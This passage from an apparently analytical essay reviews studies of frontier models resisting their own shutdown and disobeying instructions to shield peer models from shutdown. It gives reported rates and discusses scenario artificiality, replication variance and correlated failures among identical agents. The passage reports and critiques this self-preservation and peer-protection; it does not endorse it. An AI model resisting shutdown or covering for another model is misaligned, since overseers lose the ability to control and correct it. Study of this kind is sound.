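Agents may also act on behalf of another model without any contact of this kind. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model from being shut down. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found that information about a peer can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1 percent of trials without such information and 43 percent with it, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2 percent and 83 percent. Other models in the test behaved differently, and some complied fully.

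Yang's result is easier to test for than the bias in the naming game. It depends on what one model reads about another, so an evaluator can reproduce it with a single agent by adding a few sentences to the context. But an evaluator who left those sentences out would have concluded that GPT-4o almost never resists.

### Constructed scenarios and identical agents

Results like these may reflect the scenario more than the models. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes Google DeepMind research on earlier reports of models that resisted their own shutdown. The resistance came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. It almost disappeared without such language, which companies' real prompts hardly ever contain.

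Dawn Song, who led the research on protecting peers, told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't stress the goal either. This answers the objection, but the scenarios were still artificial. The models worked for a fictional company, had information about their past relations with the peer, and faced a task that would lead to the peer's shutdown if they did it honestly. A model might treat this as a story in which it is expected to save a colleague. Song's team lists role-playing as one possible explanation, along with imitation of the training text and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

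*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) replicated the main tests with five models. In most scenarios it confirmed that models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, but the rates were unstable. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model. When a human employee facing dismissal replaced the peer, the four models tested protected the human about as much. So the behaviour doesn't seem to be a special loyalty among AI systems, though its cause remains unknown. It would still be a problem for a company that used one model to grade the work of another model or of its staff.

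Comparing a team with a single agent is also difficult because the team usually has more tools, more text to read and more computing time, so a difference in results may come from these extra resources. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organizing agents while keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same. On 100 questions from a prediction market, no difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They could have missed real differences with so few questions, but the result is a reason for caution about claims that a particular team structure causes a particular failure.

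The evidence from real incidents is even harder to interpret. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the platform, the timing, human intervention and the similarity of the agents all affect a deployed system at once. They recommend building small simulations in which researchers can change one of these at a time. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they kept roles and prompts fixed and varied only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom. This supports their claim that interaction contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show how often the same conditions occur in real systems.

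Shared training better explains some of these effects, but they can still be harmful. In the naming game, every agent came from the same model, so every agent favoured M after the same histories. If half of the population had favoured Q to the same degree, the average after two interactions would have been 50 percent instead of 56.3 percent. The interaction amplified a tendency that all the copies shared but that appeared only once they had a history.

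A team also gets less protection from its size when its agents are identical. Under the Byzantine generals bound, 31 machines can tolerate ten faulty ones, whatever the cause of the faults. But if all 31 are copies of one model, a message that misleads one may well mislead the others, so all 31 can fail at once. Using different models should make this less likely, as it did with collusion between pricing agents. It may not help with every failure, since the eight models that protected their peers came from six different companies.
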